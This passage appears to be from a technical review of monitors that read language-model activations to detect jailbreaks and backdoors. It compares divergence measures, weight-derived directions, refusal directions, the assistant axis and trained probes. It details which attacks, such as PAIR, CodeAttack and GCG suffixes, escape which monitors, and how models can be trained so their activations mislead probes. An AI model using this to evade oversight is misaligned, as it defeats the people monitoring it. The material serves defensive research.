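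The usual training examples help to explain this. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with half a harmful answer, so the model gets little practice at stopping partway. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an argument about how training updates the weights. Once a response has begun as a refusal, the base model already predicts the rest with some confidence, so training has little error to correct. The paper proves that if the base model gives the right next token a probability above 1 − ε, training can change that prediction at a rate of at most C × √(2ε), where C limits how fast the weights can change the model's raw scores. This limit is 0.14 × C at a probability of 0.99, but at 0.5 it is C, which is no reduction. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is already high for ordinary prose, where many wordings are possible,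 and present their measurements as support for a softer version of the assumption. The mechanism is plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it for real refusals.

Other training methods can spread the effect over more of the response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report that training models on safety examples in order of difficulty extended alignment beyond the first few tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models to work through safety questions, reports that divergence stays high throughout responses to safety prompts. A monitor that relies on the early peak would therefore need to be checked on each new model.

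### What a monitor of divergence could see

If a model's divergence from its base version peaks early, as is usual, a loss of safety training's influence should be easiest to see at the start of the response. If a jailbreak makes the model begin an answer instead of a refusal, its predictions should move closer to those of the base model. But a monitor that checks only the start could miss a prefill attack. Because the attacker supplies the first tokens, the model may still strongly favour a refusal at the first position, and divergence there may be high, even though the response continues without a refusal.

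A monitor that reads only later text has less signal to use. Divergence from the base model is low there even when nobody has attacked the model's safety training, so an attack can't reduce it much.

Low divergence is also normal for harmless requests when the two models differ only in safety training. *SAVeR²* reports very low values on general data and treats this as a success, since it means that safety training didn't change the model's other abilities. For a monitor, this is a problem, as it is with the likelihood ratio, because a successful jailbreak and a harmless request would both give low readings.

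Using the base model as the reference does not clearly solve this problem, because the comparison then also picks up everything else the model learned in post-training. For example, *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to respond, and compares aligned and unaligned versions with each other and with the base model. The aligned and unaligned versions differ most around the token that gives the decision, and then converge. Both differ sharply from the base model at the first position and stay different throughout, because they have learned to assess first, while the base model starts answering immediately. A monitor that compared either version with the base model would mostly measure this change of format.

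A low divergence between a model and its base version is informative mainly when there is separate evidence that the request is harmful. A monitor could combine the two, but it would need a good detector of harmful requests, and the divergence would have to provide information that the detector doesn't.

The published curves are also averages over many prompts. They show that the typical divergence changes with position, but an operator needs to know how much it varies between individual inputs. Qi and colleagues used plain harmful requests and forced the answers, so they did not measure the divergence when a jailbreak prompt led the model to write an answer itself.

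Bach and colleagues come closer to comparing harmful and harmless inputs. They counted "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. Responses to harmful requests with forced openings averaged 45 of these tokens early on and 35 later, compared with 30 and 25 for harmless requests. The paper gives no detection rate. A high count need not mean that post-training has lost its influence, because base-favoured tokens are the ones that post-training made less likely. Most of them were punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with the Llama 3 chat model, so some of the difference may come from the change of version.

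Their most useful result for premise 2, that successful jailbreaks lower post-training's influence, comes from amplifying the effect of post-training. At each step, they lowered the scores of base-favoured tokens in proportion to the gap between the two models. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the success rate of an attack that forced the first four tokens fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This resembles the missing TuCo experiment, which would turn up the fine-tuning component during a successful jailbreak. The result suggests that restoring post-training's influence can restore safe behaviour.

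The intervention was strong, though, raising the divergence from the base model to about 10 at the start and 6 later, compared with the usual 1.8 and 0.5. Text that far from the base model's predictions could be poor or even incoherent, and an incoherent response would not count as a successful attack. Scores on nine standard benchmarks mostly changed by a point or two, but the benchmarks would not show whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests. Bach and colleagues also say that having to load and run both models limits practical use.

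### Weight Watch: directions taken from the weights

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, present Weight Watch, a method that needs the base model only once, before monitoring begins. Within each layer, it takes the two weight matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention component and one in the component after it. For each matrix it computes:

ΔW = fine-tuned weights − base weights = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

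The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the layer's input (v) and writes one direction to its output (u), with strength σ. Weight Watch keeps the output directions of the 20 pieces with the largest σ from each matrix, or 40 per layer. Fine-tuning changed the layer's output weights most in these directions.

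While the model runs, the monitor compares every token's activations with each direction, using cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · u) ÷ (length of a × length of u)

The similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. For example, activations of (3, 4) have a similarity of 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 to the direction (1, 0). The monitor records the lowest and highest values for each direction over a large sample of ordinary conversations. If those values had ranged from −0.3 to 0.5, the monitor would flag a value of 0.6. The method needs no examples of the behaviour it is meant to detect.

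Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants during training and later sets off with a trigger, here a string that makes the model comply with harmful requests. They learned the normal ranges from a mix of about 50,000 real and synthetic conversations, and measured false positives on conversations held back from that mix. Their summary gives a detection rate of 93% to 100% across nine set-ups, with false positives below 1%. The full results support this for eight of the nine. In the ninth, which used several alternative triggers, the monitor flagged 27.27% of cases after reading the prompt and 66.67% by the end of the response.

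They attribute the low figure to trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that were common in the ordinary conversations. A repeat with unusual trigger words raised detection on prompts to 52.53%, but detection by the end of the response reached only 69.70%. The repeat's training data left the model somewhat incoherent, so the test is not clean, but it gives the explanation little support.

Weight Watch outperformed a simpler score, the size of the difference between models' internal representations, on five models with backdoors planted through reinforcement learning. It caught 98.72% to 100% of triggered prompts with under 2% false positives, while the simpler score caught 11.50% to 97.44% at a 2% false positive rate. The size of the difference alone can therefore be an unreliable sign of what fine-tuning is doing, at least for backdoors.

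A second set of tests used models trained to "unlearn" a topic and measured whether the monitor could detect questions on that topic. By the end of the response, the monitor had flagged 91.00% of these questions for a model trained to forget Harry Potter, 95.42% for one trained to disrupt its own processing of harmful content, and only 36.21% for one trained to forget hazardous biological and cybersecurity knowledge. It wrongly flagged at most 1.79% of ordinary conversations.

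#### The bound on false positives

Recording the extremes of normal traffic also gives a simple mathematical limit on false alarms. Suppose the monitor has seen n − 1 ordinary conversations and receives another of the same kind. For any one direction, each of the n conversations is equally likely to have the highest value, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n. The same is true for a record low. The chance of a false alarm on that direction is therefore 2/n, and with t directions:

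false positive rate ≤ 2t ÷ n

In a model with 32 layers, Weight Watch monitors 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions, because it leaves out the last three layers for numerical stability. When n is 50,000, the bound is 2 × 1,160 ÷ 50,000, or 4.6%. The implementation keeps separate ranges for the user's text and the model's, which doubles the number of checks and raises the bound to 9.3%. The measured rates were much lower, between 0.20% and 0.70% in the backdoor tests. This is probably partly because the bound adds up the risk from every direction, while an unusual conversation is likely to go outside the previous range on several at once. The implementation also allows a small margin before it flags anything.

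The proof assumes that new conversations resemble the old ones. A new product or a sudden change in what users talk about could cause more false alarms than the bound permits. The monitor also widens the range it accepts after each flag, so it may miss a second use of the same trigger. This is why the detection rates are for triggers "on first sight".

#### A behaviour appearing or fading

Weight Watch detects when a behaviour added by fine-tuning appears. A backdoor is inactive in ordinary traffic, so when its trigger sets it off, some activations can go well outside their usual range. A jailbreak that weakens safety training instead prevents a refusal that should have appeared. If safety training pushes activations along a certain direction when a request is harmful, and the jailbreak stops that push, the activations would stay about where they are for a harmless request, in the middle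 of the normal range, where a test for extreme values would not flag them.

The 95.42% detection rate for the model trained to disrupt harmful content suggests that the monitor can detect when this kind of safety training becomes active. A jailbreak that stopped this training from becoming active might reduce the signal.

Zhong and Raghunathan present it as an advantage that their method can distinguish planted backdoors from universal jailbreaks. The conversations they used to learn the normal ranges also included some jailbreaks, which makes similar attacks less likely to fall outside those ranges. The method might still flag a jailbreak for pushing some other trained behaviour, such as role-play, to an extreme, but their results are not evidence that it can detect weakened safety training.

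### Tests of a whole model

Some tools check the model's weights as a whole for weakened safety training, rather than its response to a particular input. This is useful because someone with access to the weights can remove safety training quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, six weight updates raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1.5% to 87.9%.

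*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) introduces Google's Activation-based Model Scanner (AMS), which tests for changes to a model's safety training. AMS measures how far apart harmful and harmless content lie in the model's activations, on the theory that safety training separates them and that removing it often reduces or rotates the separation. The evaluation covered 14 model configurations from four families, including base models and versions modified to remove refusals. AMS classified 10 of the 14 correctly (71%), using thresholds chosen without the model under test. Because the sample is so small, a standard 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 45% to 88%.

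Models with lower separation scores also tended to comply with more of the 20 harmful prompts tested. This correlation was moderate (r = −0.546), but the rank correlation was weaker and not statistically significant. The score failed most clearly on DarkIdol, a model fine-tuned to be uncensored. DarkIdol complied with 97% of the prompts, yet its activations still separated harmful from harmless content strongly and in the original direction. *Detecting Safety Training Modification* classes this kind of change as undetectable from activations alone.

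Even a perfect version of AMS would not detect a jailbreak. A jailbreak changes the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so the scan would give the same result before and after a successful attack. A good result shows that the model has safety training, but not whether a given input has bypassed it.

The two kinds of test can still be useful together. Weight Watch sets its baseline from the model it monitors, and an operator would usually set a threshold for TuCo in the same way. If someone had already removed the model's safety training, both methods would treat its absence as normal. An operator who downloads a model from an unfamiliar source therefore has reason to test the whole model before monitoring individual inputs.

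## Refusal and assistant-character signals that need no base model

TuCo, the likelihood ratio and Weight Watch all require a second set of weights at some stage, but other signals need only the post-trained model. Researchers have found directions in a model's activations that track whether it is about to refuse, and others that track how far it is acting as the assistant its developers trained. These signals also suit premise 1 better in one respect, because a refusal direction concerns refusal specifically, while TuCo combines everything the model learned in post-training.

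### Computing a refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the activations at the formatting tokens that follow the instruction, averaged them for each group, and subtracted:

refusal direction = mean activations on harmful instructions − mean activations on harmless instructions

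This gives one candidate for every combination of layer and token position. They tested the candidates on a separate set of instructions and kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

To take a reading on a new prompt, a monitor projects the activations a onto the direction r:

projection = (a · r) ÷ length of r

Dividing by the length of a as well gives the cosine similarity, which Weight Watch uses. If the harmful instructions average (4, 3) and the harmless ones average (1, −1), the refusal direction is (3, 4), which has a length of 5.

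| Prompt | Activations | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmful instruction | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| Average harmless instruction | (1, −1) | −0.2 | −0.14 |
| Invented jailbreak | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

To remove the direction, the software subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it. That turns (4, 3) into (1.12, −0.84), which has a projection of zero. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and token in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that the information could be dangerous. These results are better causal evidence than exists for TuCo, which has not been tested this way on harmful requests.

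Papers differ in how they compute the refusal direction. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) compares prompts the model refused with prompts it answered, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. It takes the reading at the last prompt token in Qwen3-8B but at the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals of tasks the model cannot do. An operator therefore has to choose a direction, a layer and a position for each model, and a direction computed from one kind of refusal may be a poor measure of another.

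### How jailbreaks change the reading

Arditi and colleagues tested one GCG-style adversarial suffix on Qwen 1.8B Chat. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token, the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high with no suffix and stayed high with the random suffix, but fell to about the level of harmless instructions with the adversarial suffix. The random-suffix control rules out the prompt's extra length as the cause, which the TuCo experiments on many-shot jailbreaking could not do.

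The eight attention components that contributed most to the refusal direction normally draw on the tokens of the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they drew mostly on the suffix instead and contributed less to refusal, which partly explains how the suffix works.

That result came from one suffix on one small model, but Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also found that cosine similarity with the refusal direction at the last token fell markedly on jailbreak prompts. They used this finding to motivate a training method that randomly removes the direction, so that the model learns to refuse without depending on it at every layer.

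These results support premise 2, that successful jailbreaks lower the influence of safety training. But a monitor that uses these signals has the same problem as one that uses the likelihood ratio or the divergence from a base model, because successful jailbreaks and harmless prompts both give low readings. An alarm for high readings would mainly flag requests that the model would refuse anyway, so the monitor needs separate evidence that a request is harmful.

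### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The same activations may contain that evidence. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examined cases where a model wrongly answered a harmful instruction or refused a harmless one. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful instruction that the model answered still resembled other harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens, the activations grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse, so the same instruction resembled harmless ones.

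To check that harmfulness and refusal were different signals, the team added a question to harmless instructions that asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", but pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", even though the same push makes a model refuse ordinary requests. On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was low overall, while the harmfulness signal stayed high for some.

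Other work has found the same gap. In *SafeDepth* (2026), which studies models that skip some layers to save computation, 62 of 200 harmful prompts (31%) produced a positive danger signal at layer 20 and still got a harmful answer. In one example, running layer 21 instead of skipping it restored the refusal. Skipping layers may cause some of these failures, so the 31% may not apply to a model that runs every layer. Liu, He and colleagues, in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, report that signals correlated with harmful prompts often appear in middle layers and weaken in later ones. They caution that a probe's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts does not show that the model uses the information.

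These findings suggest that a monitor should raise the alarm when the harm reading is high and the refusal reading is low. This rule would not flag ordinary prompts, which have a low harm reading, or requests that the model is about to refuse, which have a high refusal reading.

### Different attacks suppress different signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *HARC* that test this rule. They computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, reading harm at the end of the instruction and refusal after the formatting tokens. They then measured three types of successful jailbreak: PAIR, which rewords the request; DAN ("do anything now"), which tells the model to play a character with no restrictions; and CodeAttack, which hides the request inside a programming task.

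They computed a separate pair of directions from the first 32 tokens of responses. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27, a late layer where the harm and refusal directions are nearly unrelated.

| Attack | Harm reading on prompt | Refusal reading on prompt | Readings during response |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | High | Low | Both high |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | Both high |
| CodeAttack | About the same as harmless | About the same as harmless | Both weaker, but distinct from harmless |

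On these results, the rule "harm high, refusal low" would catch DAN but miss PAIR and CodeAttack. PAIR meets neither condition, because its rewording lowers the harm reading below that of a benign prompt while the refusal reading stays high. An alarm for a high reading on either direction would catch both DAN and PAIR, along with plain harmful requests. No threshold on these two prompt readings would separate CodeAttack from ordinary use. A monitor that reads one direction at one position is therefore specialised to a type of attack.

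Readings from the response look more promising. Chua and colleagues say the signals return too late to redirect the model, which has already committed to answering. But a separate monitor can still interrupt the response then, and if the service holds back the first 32 tokens, the user sees none of the harmful text.

It is uncertain how well this would work, because *HARC* describes how groups of prompts differ on average and does not test a detector. Chua and colleagues also plotted each type of attack at the response token where its signal peaked, which a monitor would not know in advance. The high refusal reading is odd because they computed the response's refusal direction by subtracting harmful answers from refusals, so a harmful answer might be expected to score low on it. The pattern is less clear in Qwen-2.5-7B, where both DAN and PAIR prompts have moderate to high readings on both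 directions.

Its main purpose is to introduce a training method that ties the two directions together, so that a harmful prompt activates both. This cut the average success rate of four attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 43.0% to 9.2%. The training also included ordinary examples of refusing, so the drop alone doesn't show that restoring the refusal signal restores refusals. Training on the same data without the tie cut the average to 15.7% and worked slightly better against PAIR (4.7% compared with 6.0%). The tie helped more against CodeAttack, which succeeded 29.0% of the time with it and 45.5% without. It also reduced wrongful refusals on one test set from 23.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary refusal training can therefore explain most of the protection against PAIR, which makes this weak evidence for premise 2.

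### Reading a window of layers and tokens

Another response to the problem is to read activations at more token positions. In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used causal tracing to look for where in a prompt the refusal signal is strongest. They took pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "How to make a bomb?" and "How to make a cake?". They ran the harmful prompt, copied its activations from a few adjacent layers at one token, and pasted them into the run on the harmless prompt. If the model then refused to explain how to make a cake, the pasted activations were enough to cause a refusal.

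Across 40 pairs, the effect was strongest in the middle layers at the tokens right after the harmful word. It then weakened and partly recovered at the last token. In a larger comparison on Llama-3.2-3B, pasting three layers at the token after the harmful word caused a refusal more than 60% of the time at its peak, compared with about 30% for the last token. Most studies take their readings at the last token, which is therefore not the best place to look.

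Attention draws only on earlier tokens, so a GCG string placed after a harmful request can change the activations at the last token but not those on the request itself. This is another reason to look earlier in the prompt, though it doesn't hold for attacks that put text before the request, such as a role-play introduction, or that reword it.

Hu and colleagues built a detector called SALO (Sparse Activation Localization Operator) on this basis. It takes the activations of every prompt token across 11 consecutive middle layers (10 to 20 in Qwen and Mistral, 5 to 15 in Llama). A small network scans these activations in patches spanning three layers and two, three or five tokens, and keeps the strongest response to each learned pattern, wherever it occurs in the prompt. They trained the detector on about 5,500 harmful and harmless prompts, after filtering out those marked as jailbreaks.

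They set the threshold so that SALO flagged 10% of the harmless questions in the XSTest test set, which resemble unsafe ones. The table gives the percentage of attack prompts flagged at that threshold. The comparison method, "one direction", is a projection onto a single harmful-minus-harmless direction at the last token, which they calibrated the same way.

| Model and detector | Plain harmful request | Prefill | GCG | AutoDAN |
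|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 88.3 | 98.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one direction | 50.4 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SALO | 98.3 | 98.8 | 85.4 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, one direction | 13.3 | 16.9 | 0.4 | 18.0 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, SALO | 99.0 | 99.4 | 96.5 | 98.8 |

The fall to zero on GCG is what one would expect from Arditi and colleagues' experiment. However, the single direction was a weak baseline, especially on Llama, where it caught only 13.3% of undisguised harmful requests. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.90, so it did separate harmful from harmless questions there, but the threshold transferred badly to other prompts. A linear probe was a much stronger baseline at the same 10% false positive rate. On Qwen it caught 82.9% of GCG prompts and 99.2% of AutoDAN prompts, although on Mistral it caught only 71.0% and 32.0%.

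Tests of SALO's parts suggest that its advantage comes mostly from searching the whole prompt for the strongest signal. Averaging over tokens instead reduced detection of AutoDAN on Llama from 100% to 0%. Keeping the search but reading each layer and token separately, rather than in patches, reduced GCG detection only from 85.4% to 80.0% and slightly increased detection of plain requests and prefill attacks. The signal therefore seems to be concentrated in a few places, and its exact path through the layers seems to matter less.

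The detection rates count attempted attacks, whether or not they worked. On Llama, 11.7% of GCG attempts succeeded without a detector, and SALO missed 14.6% of attempts. If both figures come from the same set of attempts, SALO could have caught anywhere from none to all of the successful ones. The Mistral result is more informative because 55.4% of GCG attempts succeeded and SALO missed only 3.5% of all attempts. Under the same assumption, it must have caught at least 93% of the successful ones.

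SALO also differs in principle from the monitor that the five premises describe. It looks for signs that a harmful request has activated the model's refusal mechanism, and relies on those signs surviving the attack, rather than measuring any weakening. Its training labels mark only whether a prompt is malicious, so it is close to a probe for harmful content that reads from well-chosen places in the model. Hu and colleagues note that it depends on the model recognising the harm internally, so a request in Base64 that the model fails to decode may not trigger it. They have not established which layers to use in models of 70 billion parameters or more, and attackers who optimise against SALO itself are also a concern.

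### The assistant axis

Some jailbreaks work by giving the model a different character to play, and a conversation can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that tracks this. They instructed three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a ghost. Each character answered 240 questions under five different instructions, for 1,200 responses. The team averaged the activations over the tokens of responses in which the model played its part, and did the same for the model's default behaviour. Then:

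assistant axis = mean activations as the default assistant − mean activations over all fully played characters

A high projection means that the model is close to its default character. The team found a similar axis in all three models when they looked for the direction along which the characters differed most, without labelling which one was the assistant. This suggests that the axis was not just a product of the subtraction. Consultants and reviewers lay towards the assistant end, and bards and ghosts towards the other.

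The axis is only partly a product of post-training. When Lu and colleagues added it to the activations of two base models, the models more often described themselves in terms of supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. Post-training appears to have selected and extended a kind of character already learned in pre-training. A low reading therefore indicates that the model has moved away from its trained default, which can happen without a loss of safety training.

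#### Drift over a conversation

Lu and colleagues tracked how the reading changes over conversations of up to 15 turns, with other AI models playing the users. They ran 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed near the assistant end when they helped with coding or writing. They drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, even without a jailbreak.

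A response's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message, not on the slow build-up that the word "drift" suggests. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. A monitor might therefore record a sudden drop after a single message, and an equally sudden recovery.

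The team also tested whether a low reading predicts harm. In the first turn, the model played one of the 275 characters and answered one of ten unrelated questions. In the second, it received a harmful request, such as one for advice on a ransomware attack. The team tried 440 harmful requests after each of the 2,750 openings. The first-turn reading correlated with the rate of harmful responses in the second turn at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

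Models near the assistant end very rarely gave harmful responses, while those far from it sometimes did, depending on the character they were playing. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far away, but the demon was more harmful. A high reading is therefore fairly reassuring, but a low one doesn't reliably indicate harm. The correlation also describes averages over 440 requests, in conversations that opened with explicit role-play, so predicting a single response in ordinary traffic would probably be harder.

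#### Keeping activations in range

The best-known result from this work concerns an intervention called activation capping. Whenever the projection onto the axis falls below a limit τ, the software raises it to τ and leaves the rest of the activations alone:

new activations = old activations + (τ − projection) × axis, if projection < τ

The axis has a length of 1, so if τ is 5, the software adds 3 along the axis when the projection is 2 and does nothing when it is 6. The team applied this to 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama, and tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a character. Without capping, the three models responded harmfully to these prompts 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced the rate by nearly 60%, with no loss on four tests of ability. Anthropic, some of whose researchers worked on the study, puts the reduction at roughly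 50% in its summary. The team chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these jailbreaks and ability tests, so the effect on new jailbreaks could be somewhat smaller.

This is good evidence that position on the axis causally influences harmful behaviour, and it supports premise 2 for jailbreaks that change the model's character. It isn't evidence that monitoring the axis would detect jailbreaks. A 60% reduction in harmful responses doesn't mean that an alarm would catch 60% of them, and it doesn't show how many harmless conversations the alarm would flag.

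A threshold that works for capping would work poorly for an alarm. Lu and colleagues set τ at about the default assistant's average reading, so about half of ordinary responses fall below it if readings are spread evenly around that average. This is acceptable for capping because a response slightly below the threshold gets only a slight adjustment. An alarm at the same threshold would flag all of those responses, and a much lower threshold would miss some of the cases that capping corrects. The therapy-like conversations would be especially difficult, since low readings are common there even when the user has done nothing wrong.

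### When the signal and the behaviour come apart

All of these monitors infer behaviour from an internal reading, and that inference can fail. Arditi and colleagues edited models' weights so that no layer could write to the refusal direction, which fixes the reading at zero for every prompt. With no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), the edited Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests. With the default system prompt, it complied with only 22.6%. For the 70B version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Since the reading was zero in both conditions, these models must have had another way of declining. PAIR produces the opposite failure, in which a high refusal reading is followed by a harmful answer.

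In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained small versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen to keep refusing harmful requests while their middle-layer activations moved close to those of an openly harmful model. They also trained each model to comply when someone added a particular small vector at one middle layer. The vector raised harmful compliance from near zero to about 90% in Gemma and Llama and about 80% in Qwen, but had little effect on the original models.

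In these models, a reading at the end of the prompt could resemble that of a harmful model even when the model then refused normally. A monitor that treated this state as a sign of danger would raise false alarms. A probe trained on the original model's responses had the opposite problem. It told refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly in both the original and the altered models (AUC of about 1.0). It correctly identified the altered models' refusals, but its confidence didn't indicate how easily those models could be made to comply.

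Jiang and colleagues present this as proof that such models can exist, and do not claim that ordinary training produces them. Adding a vector to the activations also requires access that a chat user lacks. Jailbreak prompts need no such access, and the altered Llama was more vulnerable to them than the original, while the altered Gemma was less vulnerable. Further training can change how a monitor's reading relates to the model's response without changing the refusals that developers see in testing. An operator who updates a model therefore has to recheck the signal against successful jailbreaks of the new version, even if the model's ordinary refusals look the same.

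## Probes trained to recognise harmful exchanges

Developers can also train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on exchanges already labelled harmful or harmless. Its score estimates whether an exchange is harmful. TuCo, the refusal direction and the assistant axis are instead candidate measures of how far post-training is shaping the response. An ideal probe and an ideal measure of weakened safety training would both raise an alarm at a successful jailbreak, but they would disagree about other exchanges:

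| Case | Example | Probe for harmful exchanges | Signal of weakened safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request, refused | A user asks how to make a nerve agent and the model declines | Alarm | No alarm |
| Successful jailbreak | The user hides the same request in a piece of code and gets an answer | Alarm | Alarm |
| Harmless request that weakens the assistant character | A user asks the model to play a ghost in a story | No alarm | Alarm |
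| Harmful help on a subject the model was never trained to refuse | A user gets help with a new kind of software attack | Alarm, if the probe's training covered the subject | No alarm |

An alarm on the refused request does little damage because the user gets no help either way, but an alarm on the ghost story is a real false positive. Premise 3 (that harmless use seldom lowers post-training's influence) depends on such cases being rare.

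The new software attack shows an advantage of probes. If safety training never covered a subject, a jailbreak has nothing to weaken there, but developers can train a probe on that subject without changing the model. However, a probe covers only the subjects in its training data. Anthropic's published probe is for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, so a jailbreak that obtained help with credit-card fraud should not trigger it. A good measure of weakened safety training might catch that jailbreak even if no one had anticipated fraud.

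Real monitors will not divide neatly into those that detect harm and those that detect weakened refusal. A probe trained to predict harmfulness labels can use any pattern in the activations that helps, including a weakened refusal signal. If most of the harmful examples are successful jailbreaks, the probe may partly learn to detect jailbreaking itself.

### From one label to a score for every token

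The simplest design is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activations by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total (the logit) into a probability:

logit = w · a + b

probability of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−logit))

If the activations are (2, −1), the probe's weights are (1.5, 0.5) and the constant is −1, the logit is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and the probability is 0.82. This is almost the same calculation as projecting onto the refusal direction, but that direction comes from subtracting two averages, while training adjusts a probe's weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples.

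A monitor that can interrupt a response needs a score at every token, but the labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry lesson, but one goes on to explain how to make a weapon and is labelled harmful, while the other stays harmless. If training applies each label to every token in its exchange, the lesson is labelled harmful in one and harmless in the other. Ordinary training then pushes the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the harmless lesson.

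Cunningham and colleagues addressed this with two changes to training. They first averaged the probe's logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens. If 15 tokens have a logit of −2 and one has a logit of 8, the average is about −1.4, so the isolated spike does not make the text look harmful. Sixteen tokens that each score 2 would average 2, which does. When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window:

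new average = α × current logit + (1 − α) × previous average

Here α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The software needs to store only the previous average rather than the last 16 logits.

Their other change was to give tokens unequal weight when calculating the training penalty. Each token's weight depends on how harmful the probe currently thinks the text is at that point:

weight of a token = e^(its averaged logit ÷ τ) ÷ sum of the same quantity over all tokens

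The constant τ sets how strongly the weighting favours high scores, and the team used τ = 1. Take an invented exchange with three scored tokens:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Plain average | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged logit | −3 | −2 | 4 | | |
| Weight | 0.1% | 0.2% | 99.7% | | |
| Penalty if the exchange is harmful | 3.05 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Penalty if the exchange is harmless | 0.05 | 0.13 | 4.02 | 1.40 | 4.00 |

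If the exchange is harmful, the probe worked as its developers want, scoring the opening as harmless and raising the alarm when the harm appeared. A plain average penalises it heavily for the opening, while the weighted average hardly penalises it. If the exchange is harmless, the alarm at the third token was a mistake, and weighting nearly triples the penalty. The larger penalty suits a monitor that stops a response at the first alarm, since one confident mistake is enough to block a harmless answer.

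The weighting also lets the probe learn where the harm is in an exchange. Even if the probe gives every token in a harmful exchange a negative logit, the token with the highest logit gets the most weight, so training raises that logit the most. Training could raise the logits of the wrong tokens, such as a stock phrase that happens to be common in the harmful examples. But if the phrase also appears in harmless exchanges, the heavy penalty for confident mistakes will push its logits back down.

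Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. They joined the activations from all layers into one vector, so the probe had a separate weight for every number at every layer. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, such a probe would have 188,416 weights. Reading every layer avoids the choice of a single layer that refusal directions require.

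The team trained the probe on graded scores from a classifier it had fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, although simple harmful-or-harmless labels worked about as well. Using more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve the probe. In tests that removed one feature at a time, the probe let the most attacks through when it used neither averaging nor weighting. Adding either one improved it, and using both worked best. Reading fewer layers made the probe worse.

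### Comparison with classifiers that read the text

Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with two separate text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to obtain CBRN information. None of these testers had contributed to the training data. One classifier was a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5, and the other was an internal model about a third of its size. Both judged the response together with the conversation. The team set the thresholds so that the probe and each classifier would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, the collection of chatbot conversations.

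The probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than the smaller classifier's and almost as low as Haiku 4.5's. This is a strong result for a single weighted sum. It is also much better evidence of practical value than exists for any of the signals of weakened training, because the probe was compared with the kind of monitor an operator would otherwise use.

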